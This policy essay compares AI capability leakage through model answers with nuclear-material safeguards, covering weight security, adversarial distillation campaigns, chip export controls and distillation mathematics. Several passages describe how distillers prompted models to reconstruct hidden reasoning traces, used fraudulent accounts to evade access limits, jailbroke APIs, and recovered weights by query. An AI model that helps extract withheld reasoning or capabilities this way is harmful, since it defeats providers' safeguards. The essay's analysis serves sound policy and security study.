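# Capability leakage through AI model outputs, compared with the use of fissile material

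## What a model gives away when it is used, and what nuclear material does not

Capability leakage occurs when outsiders acquire an AI model's abilities through the answers it gives them. It requires no break-in or stolen file. Nuclear technology, which writers on AI policy often use as a precedent, seems at first to have no equivalent.

A household that buys electricity from a nuclear power station receives no uranium. The electricity is the same as that from a gas turbine, so buying it for fifty years would bring the household no closer to making reactor fuel or a bomb. Someone who buys answers from an AI model receives text, which is what developers train AI models on. With enough of those answers, a rival can train a second model to do some of what the first one does, without taking the first model from its owner's machines.

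### The file and the answers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The weights therefore hold whatever the model learns. RAND, an American research institute that has studied how to protect weights, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

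Weights are stored in computer files that can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for a person with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own chips and can also retrain it, for instance to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. This is why there is interest in weight security, the measures that keep anyone from copying or stealing the file. RAND's researchers, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), gave the economic reason. The weights combine the results of several costly inputs (computing power, prepared data and better algorithms), and in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety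 Report 2026*, although AI data centres may be unable to hold off the best-resourced attackers.

Some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights closed and sell access through a serving interface, either a chat product or a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send queries and get answers back. Each query goes to the provider's data centre, where the provider's chips use the weights to compute an answer, and only that answer is sent back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also distinguishes people who download the weights, who can run and adapt a model without depending on the provider, from people with remote access, who can't.

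The likeness to the power station ends with distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained it in a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). A big network predicts the next word in a sentence, a smaller network trains to mimic those predictions, and the smaller one ends up almost as good even though the two work quite differently inside. The student therefore picks up the teacher's behaviour without copying its file, and none of the numbers in the two files need match. An outsider usually sees only the finished text and not the predictions behind it, which makes distillation harder but not impossible.

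Companies routinely do this to their own models. A large model is expensive to run, so its owner also wants a smaller, cheaper one for the many customers whose questions don't need the large one. The large model can generate as many worked examples as the small one requires. Nothing leaks in this case, because the same company owns both models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this use of the method as common and legitimate.

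The procedure is much the same when the student belongs to a competitor. Distillation is called adversarial when it violates the provider's terms or evades its limits on access. In the same post, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of adversarial distillation through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own counts, about its own competitors, and they don't measure what the students learned. The post's description of the traffic is more useful. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back up its findings with complete reasoning. An honest customer might send the same prompt and pay for the same answer that would teach a student. Anthropic was suspicious because variations on the prompt arrived tens of thousands of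 times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Traces are more useful than answers alone for training a student model because they show how to reach a result as well as the result. Most leading providers now hide the traces or show only a summary. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get round this by prompting Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished response, and that Moonshot, at a later stage, tried to reconstruct the traces.

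### Why a bomb-maker needs the material

The fissile material used in weapons is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. Neither can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the useful isotope, so a state that wants a bomb has to concentrate it in centrifuges or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that few states have ever been able to do either on an industrial scale.

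Knowledge is much less of an obstacle than the material. According to VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a paper from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, a group without state backing could possibly build a crude device from public information. The main bottleneck for such a group is therefore getting the material, which is why nuclear security concentrates on a substance in a known set of buildings.

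Two systems guard nuclear material. One is physical protection, the guards, barriers and controls that stop theft. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names the two principles behind physical protection. "Defence in depth" puts several independent barriers in a thief's way so that no single failure is enough to allow a theft. The "graded approach" reserves the strictest security for the most sensitive targets, above all weapons-usable material.

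Material accounting means measuring and recording nuclear material so that any missing amount can be detected. It is the basis of the safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert civil material to weapons. According to Gomes, the agency tracks all the nuclear material in a state's territory and supplements these records with seals, cameras and inspections. Most inspections are routine, and their frequency depends on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through it. The agency can also request a special inspection when it doesn't have enough information.

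The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium with 20 per cent or more of that isotope). For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are the approximate amounts at which the agency can no longer exclude the making of a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for losses in processing, and warns that they are commonly misread as the minimum a bomb could need. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits, so a lower figure would require more visits.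 Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kg would roughly double the number of inspections.

All this works because a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, so a theft leaves the vault short. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original intact, and a customer who pays for answers does not copy the weights at all. A provider can log its queries, but it is hard to see what the significant quantity would be, because ten thousand answers about cookery give away something very different from ten thousand reasoning traces about programming.

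A nuclear supplier can also sell reactor fuel while withholding the dangerous part, the ability to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero describe US energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries in which the partner receives fuel for a light-water reactor and agrees not to enrich uranium. The partner gets decades of power, but running the reactor teaches it little about how to make the fuel. Some uses of nuclear material are partial exceptions because they leave behind informative traces, such as spent fuel and the debris of bomb tests.

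### Weights as the "fissile core"

Several writers have applied this way of thinking to AI, but they don't all compare the same parts. Irma Arguello makes the most direct comparison in a paper for the non-proliferation organisation NPSGlobal, calling model weights the "fissile core" of AI. The comparison implies that weights should be protected and not published. Arguello argues that releasing them permanently hands over operational power, because a downloaded model has no kill switch.

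Hinton has argued for much the same policy, a ban on open-sourcing big models. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, by Balakrishnan and McIntyre, reports that he likened open-sourcing them to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. His comparison is with finished weapons rather than nuclear material. His reason, given in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, is that once the weights are released, bad actors can fine-tune a large model (train it further) for their own ends.

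In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare enriched uranium to advanced AI chips rather than to model weights. They want governments to control the chips through licences that record where each one is, in-person inspections, tamper-evident cameras, and firmware that can disable a chip if it turns up in the wrong country. They class weights with sensitive information such as weapon designs and bioweapon protocols, which nobody can recall after publication. They recommend securing weights well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think that keeping out a rival superpower's spies is implausible and that trying would do more harm than good.

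This second mapping accounts for copying better, since a weapon design, like a file of weights, can be copied and taken while the original stays in place. But it leaves out customers, because no government uses its secret bomb designs to answer questions from the public. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on publicly available AI systems, including filters on questions and answers and identity checks on customers, but they aim these at people who want help with a weapon. The filters would not catch a distiller who asks for ordinary data analysis, though identity checks would presumably make it harder to open 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

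*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy document, proposes that the country treat AI in general as it treats nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons systems. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels adapted partly from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

Critics of the comparison have mostly focused on how easily models can be copied. Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Gomes argues that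 weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because code is so easy to copy, so Gomes would put the controls on chips.

These are good objections to treating a file like a metal, but a defender of the comparison could reply that the file should be properly secured. Distillation raises a different problem for the comparison, because it uses the model's answers and doesn't require a copy of the file. Gomes lists distillation among the threats and proposes countering it with a mix of watermarks, registries of where models came from, legal liability, and secure hardware that shields the weights. Shielding the weights protects the file, but the model still produces the answers that distillation uses.

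Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the developers it covers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A distiller with a working account can train another model on the outputs without doing any of these things to the weights.

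The value of locking a model's weights depends on how much of its ability others can copy through queries. If a student model can pick up most of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost, even a perfect lock gives its owner little more than a head start. If students pick up only narrow skills, or need nearly as much computing power and expertise as the teacher's developer did, the lock keeps most of its value. Serious leakage would be a reason to extend security rules from the stored file to the serving interface, but not a conclusive one, because a rule that made the answers useless for distillation might also make them useless to legitimate customers.

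## Three views on whether locked weights are enough

American AI developers and US security agencies argue that rivals can learn so much from a model's answers that the serving interface needs guarding as well as the weights. Some researchers who train models think rivals learn far less from answers than the developers suggest. If these researchers are right, the weights remain the main thing to protect. Other critics, including the Chinese government, object to treating a model's answers as a proliferation risk at all.

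### Guarding the interface as well as the file

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most direct link between distillation and weight security. US companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes to catch disloyal insiders, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a distiller gets round these defences because it doesn't need the weights. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had been trying since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. They manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated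 with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

A distiller can also get more from a stronger model than answers to imitate. CNAS describes how the stronger model can write practice material for a weaker one, supply reasoning traces, clean errors out of existing data, and grade the weaker model's work. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and gets a reward for good results. Simple software can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a whole codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) adds that a customer can submit a piece of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it. The Forum acknowledges that people also do all these things for harmless reasons, which makes distillers hard to detect.

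Some of the complaint is commercial, which on its own would not obviously justify security rules. OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo of 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.

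The safety argument is that a student model can learn chemistry or programming from a teacher's ordinary answers without learning to refuse help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Its owner may then publish the weights. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that publication multiplies the risk because the capability then spreads beyond any single government's control. In its October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that distillers can choose which capabilities to copy. Someone planning cyberattacks, for example, can aim every query at advanced coding.

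US agencies put more weight on rivalry with China. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. On 8 September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) summarises the advisory for the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper that rejects the charge. The agencies claimed that distillation keeps narrowing the gap between Chinese and American models and strengthens military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies.

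Companies may also have too little reason to guard the interface on their own, because defences cost money and distillers are paying customers. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 许 (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected models if other providers didn't follow. This is a standard case for a common rule, since a careful provider loses sales and the leak continues elsewhere.

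Nobody has shown how large the gain from these campaigns is. CNAS infers it from the effort involved, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable firms in a fierce market to run such campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument that the firms gain something, but API access costs little compared with a data centre, so the campaigns would make sense even for a modest gain. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

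### Chips and answers

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training. Developers without enough chips can still buy model outputs computed in American data centres. CNAS notes that this frees Chinese developers' own scarce chips for other work.

Anthropic thinks distillation also distorts the debate about whether chip controls work. When Chinese models improve quickly, observers tend to conclude that clever engineering has overcome the controls. According to Anthropic, the improvement depended in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, so it is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

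Anthropic adds that extraction at scale also requires advanced chips, and concludes that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. These claims are in some tension, because if copying takes a great many chips, the controls already limit it and the open interface matters less, while if it takes few, the controls can do little about it. Both of Anthropic's claims could be true if distillation makes a strong model much cheaper but still expensive. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many chips a distiller needs, and much of its argument depends on that number.

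Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's post the same month with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, which is close to Anthropic's account, and thinks getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. But his priorities differ from Anthropic's, because fully restricting distillation looks almost impossible to him and he expects limits on chip sales to achieve far more.

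AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is less optimistic about controlling chips. It argues that export controls give the controlling country a temporary lead but also give competitors a reason to look for substitutes. The article doesn't discuss distillation, but buying a model's answers to train another model when chips are scarce looks like such a substitute.

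### How much a student has to do for itself

Lambert's doubts about distillation come from how developers now train their best models. After initial training on huge amounts of text, they use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word, and then reinforcement learning. A teacher's answers can easily serve as the examples for fine-tuning. They are much less useful in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely. The student therefore has to generate the attempts itself, which Lambert says takes up most of the computing.

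Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, made a similar case in June 2026. Millidge says that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start", meaning some initial competence for reinforcement learning to build on, and that the big advances come afterwards. On this view, cutting Chinese developers off from Western models would not hamper them greatly. When DeepSeek developed R1, the reasoning model it released in early 2025, it also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from example traces. This was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked.

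A rough calculation shows why developers still want a cold start. If a student solves a certain kind of problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^64. With a success rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 6 per cent, so on most problems the student gets no reward to learn from. If a teacher's traces first raise the success rate to one in twenty, the chance is about 96 per cent.

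Millidge accepts that a developer needs some first successes to train on but doesn't think they need to come from a foreign teacher model. A developer can let its own model try many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts and repeat, though this takes computing power. It can also pay experts for worked solutions, as Western developers do in mathematics, medicine and finance. Millidge describes this as distilling from humans, and China has plenty of experts too. In Millidge's experience, the first successes are rarely the bottleneck. It is harder to build reliable automatic marking and varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, and each developer has to do this for itself.

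Even the fine-tuning stage is more complicated than copying. Lambert reports many cases in which training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Teams that publish their training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected model works best. He describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process that ends in extensive reinforcement learning, and thinks distillation is becoming less important as that last stage grows.

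Lambert and Millidge both discuss how much Chinese developers depend on American models, and neither draws a conclusion about weight security. Using their work to argue for protecting the weights first requires the further claim that stolen weights give a rival much more than a large set of model outputs does.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights supports that claim, because a thief who takes the weights avoids nearly all the cost of training. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but the weight file may reveal it. Guarding the file is practical because its size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and most people who work with the model never need to read all the weights.

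But RAND did recognize that outputs carry risk. Its list of 38 ways to attack weights includes distillation and "model extraction", in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which is a table of numbers that represent tokens. The experts RAND consulted rated full extraction anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND's recommendations don't cover misuse of legitimate APIs, though RAND says protecting against it also matters.

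The main objection to relying on locked weights is that a strong rival may need only the start that distillation provides. Lambert himself says that distillation can bring massive gains when a developer has no training pipeline of its own for a skill. His example of a likely use is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Developers with good reinforcement learning of their own are best able to build on such a start, and Lambert credits the Chinese laboratories with this ability. The advantage from distillation may also persist through later training. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which students trained on exact reasoning traces beat students trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a little reinforcement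 learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would survive the much longer training that Lambert has in mind.

The two arguments also address different questions. Lambert and Millidge ask whether Chinese developers could keep up without American outputs, while the Frontier Model Forum worries that someone will copy one dangerous skill without its safeguards. A student model could fall well short of its teacher overall and still be good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to do harm.

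### Distillation as ordinary practice

An AI Frontiers article objects to the nuclear comparison for reasons that don't depend on distillation. It followed an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as an example for governing AI. The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that outsiders can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China.

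The article also argues that nuclear technology has one overriding strategic use, whereas AI is useful across the whole economy, and that developers need to sell access widely to make money. This argument applies fairly strongly to model outputs, because a company can't withhold them while making its money by selling them. AI Frontiers prefers to build on bodies that already set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

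Lambert makes a narrower complaint in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026). He dislikes the term "distillation attack", which Anthropic uses. He agrees that some Chinese developers are jailbreaking APIs, which means tricking models into giving up what their owners meant to withhold, and he wants this stopped. But he would call it jailbreaking or abuse. Distillation is a training method that almost everyone uses, and he fears that policymakers will come to see the method itself as a kind of crime.

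Lambert gives good examples of how common distillation is. His institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned much from Chinese open-weight ones. During the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," and when asked if that meant yes, he said, "Partly." Providers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models with the outputs, but Lambert says providers have largely not enforced the rule. The legal claim is also modest. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had found as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

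Lambert fears that hasty rules will hurt the wrong people. He thinks Congress could create enough legal risk around Chinese open-weight models to drive them out of American use, though he doesn't expect it to ban open models outright. Academics and small companies depend on the Chinese models. Replacements would take more than six months to build and win users, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects. Chinese companies would probably go on distilling regardless. Lambert also cites the investor Kevin Xu, who thinks American companies may benefit from letting distillation continue. Xu argues that a developer that relies on distillation to get close to the frontier may never learn the techniques it needs to take the lead, so cutting it off could create a stronger competitor in the long run.

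The Chinese government rejects the accusation. On 9 September 2026, the day after the US advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that distillation is a common and essentially neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson called the allegations groundless, accused the United States of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence and acknowledged distillation as a legitimate technique.

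The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Nvidia's use of Chinese models supports the ministry's claim about American practice, but it differs from the conduct Anthropic complains of. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it, and a developer that trains on such a model doesn't need fraudulent accounts. xAI is a better example for the ministry, since Musk admitted to distilling a closed American competitor.

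Authors and publishers have a related grievance. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now object when others train on those models' outputs. *distilling the arguments down*, a post on a newsletter about AI and copyright, describes the mockery of OpenAI's complaints in early 2025. The news site 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". According to the post, the backlash was strong enough that the developers quickly stopped complaining in public for a time. Millidge's comparison with human experts is more favorable to the companies, because those experts agreed to the work and were paid for it.

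These are good reasons to doubt the companies' moral standing and to be careful about how a law defines the offence, but they don't settle the security question. A copied model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous however common copying is and however badly the original developer had treated novelists. Lambert's position is compatible with a well-guarded interface, since he says he wants American companies to be able to offer their APIs without leaking what they meant to protect.

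### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is about how much ability a model's outputs can transfer, which experiments can help answer. Researchers can train one student model with a teacher's outputs and another without them, then compare the two after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The results may not hold for long. CNAS warns that a teacher's value as a grader probably differs greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

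It is harder to measure how much rivals have gained. CNAS says a direct test would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to extract, or Chinese developers may have chosen to spend limited resources on skills that customers will pay for.

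People also disagree about whether anyone can defend the interface. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in July 2026 that technology could solve the problem, even as his company was pressing the US government to act. By October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's "almost impossible", although a distiller can still go to another provider. Lambert had mentioned the more drastic option of no longer selling API access to the best models and offering them only inside the developer's own products, but he didn't expect any leading company to risk it soon.

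Defences also have drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei points out that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and use them to supervise software agents, because strange reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If the provider hides the reasoning, the customer may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage.

The value of securing a model's weights depends on what else a rival can get, including the model's answers and the techniques used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), looks at the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These sit in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they are much harder to contain than a file on a secured server. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power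 needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that learns the techniques can therefore train a comparable model more cheaply without stealing the weights or buying any answers. One could take this as a reason to concentrate on the weights, which can at least be locked up, or as a sign that locking them up delays rivals for less time than it seems to.

AI Frontiers argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If that is right, a student model that picks up half of its teacher's ability brings partial commercial and military benefits, and no particular amount of leakage should trigger an alarm. The safety argument for guarding the interface depends on something closer to a threshold, at least for a few skills. A model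 that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a different kind of problem from one that almost can, and for skills like that, a limit on leakage comparable to the IAEA's significant quantity would at least make sense.

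## How much ability passes through a model's answers

A student model can learn from the probabilities its teacher assigns to each possible next word, from the teacher's finished answers or reasoning traces, or from the teacher's grading of the student's own attempts. A model's owner can use all of these methods, but a customer with an API account mostly can't use the ones that carry the most information per word.

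### Learning from probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more, and turns the scores into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network to match a large one's whole set of probabilities. If the teacher's score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ, its probability is

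*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens have more influence on training. The student's probabilities *q*ᵢ(*T*) come from its own scores in the same way, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*T*) log *q*ᵢ(*T*)

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor *T*² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. When Hinton and colleagues knew the right answer, they also added the ordinary loss for that answer.

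Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the teacher must complete the sentence "She poured the tea into a ...". It gives "cup" a score of 4, "mug" 3 and "shoe" −1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent, and at a temperature of 2 they are 59, 36 and 5 per cent. A student that starts by giving each word a probability of one-third has a loss of 4.39 at the higher temperature, and the lowest possible loss is 3.30. Training raises its score for "cup" a lot, raises "mug" slightly and lowers "shoe" a lot. The student learns from this single position that people pour tea into mugs but hardly ever into shoes.

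### Learning from text

Someone who sees only the teacher's finished sentence sees the word "cup" and none of the alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning works with text of this kind. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

which is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In the tea example, this training pushes the student towards "cup" and away from "mug" and "shoe" equally, although the teacher thought "mug" quite likely.

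A distiller who can't see the teacher's probabilities can make up for it with more text. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post for the AI company Thinking Machines, that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of those probabilities, so training on it pursues the same objective as training on the probabilities themselves. If the teacher finished the sentence 1,000 times, it would write "cup" about 727 times, "mug" 268 times and "shoe" 5 times. Hiding the probabilities therefore raises the distiller's costs but doesn't block distillation.

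Lu also describes a problem that is harder to solve with more text. The student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no examples of how to recover, and the errors build up over a long task. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a beginner rarely reaches.

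Training on reasoning traces uses the same loss, but the text the student learns to reproduce includes the trace. A bare answer to a maths problem, such as "408", gives the student almost nothing to imitate. A trace may run to thousands of tokens, and most of its steps are small ones that the student could nearly have taken itself. After training, the student also writes out steps before answering, so it does more computation on each question.

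### Learning from marked attempts

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning and write new tasks for the student. The disadvantage of grading, according to Lu, is that one grade for a whole attempt carries little information. It indicates that the answer was wrong but not which step went wrong.

Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because grading is messy and the cost would be too high. But the cost depends on the size of the run. For *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained a maths model on about 175,000 attempts of at most 32,768 tokens each. They could check the answers automatically, but a teacher model grading every attempt would have read up to 5.7 billion tokens, which would cost less than $30,000 at an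 assumed $5 per million tokens. Lambert's objection about cost is therefore strongest for the far larger runs of leading developers.

On-policy distillation gives the student more detailed feedback. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. In Lu's chess comparison, this is a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves. Ma and colleagues minimise

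*L* = average over the student's attempts of (1/*n*) Σₜ Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)]

where *n* is the number of tokens in the attempt, *v* runs over the vocabulary, and *q* and *p* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at that point in the text. The quantity inside is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's that gives most weight to the tokens the student tends to write. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and scores it as log *p* − log *q*. A student that gave each word one-third in the tea example would score +0.8 for writing "cup", −0.2 for "mug" and −4.2 for "shoe".

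Ma and colleagues used the method to combine several skills in one model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a broad set of examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the fine-tuned model as separate specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. A fresh copy of the fine-tuned model then learned from all three, with the matching specialist doing the scoring for each prompt.

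The student closed 94 per cent of the gap between the starting model and the specialists. Ordinary fine-tuning on text written by the same specialists closed an average of 82 per cent, but its results varied widely by skill. It slightly outperformed the specialist in instruction following but closed only 65 per cent of the gap in software engineering, where tasks can take up to 50 rounds of interaction. That difference would be expected if errors build up over long tasks.

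On-policy distillation also needed less data, matching the specialist at instruction following after about 25,000 samples, while reinforcement learning on all the skills together needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. Xiaomi has used the method on a 309-billion-parameter model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model and cites earlier recipes from DeepSeek and Nvidia. In all this work, whoever trains the student also owns the teachers.

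### What a customer can get

Commercial interfaces mainly sell text, so they allow some of these methods and not others.

| Training method | What the student's developer needs from the teacher | Available through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | No, at most for a few leading tokens |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Finished text | Yes |
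| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The full trace | Usually only a summary |
| Grading and writing tasks | Judgements or new tasks, as text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Generally not |

Some providers also help customers with distillation, on terms the providers set. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom versions of its models.

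On-policy distillation is hard for outsiders because the teacher has to return probabilities for text it didn't write. The student and teacher also need to divide text into the same tokens, or the probabilities don't line up. Even for someone who owns the teachers, full probabilities from many of them are "trivial to write down and expensive to serve", according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. An outsider can instead ask a closed model to comment on the student's attempts, but this gives rougher feedback. Someone who stole the weights could compute the probabilities directly, which would make the stolen model a much better teacher than any that a customer can buy.

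### Recovering weights by query

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a table of weights through OpenAI's API. They calculated the last layer of two models directly from the models' answers, without training a student model.

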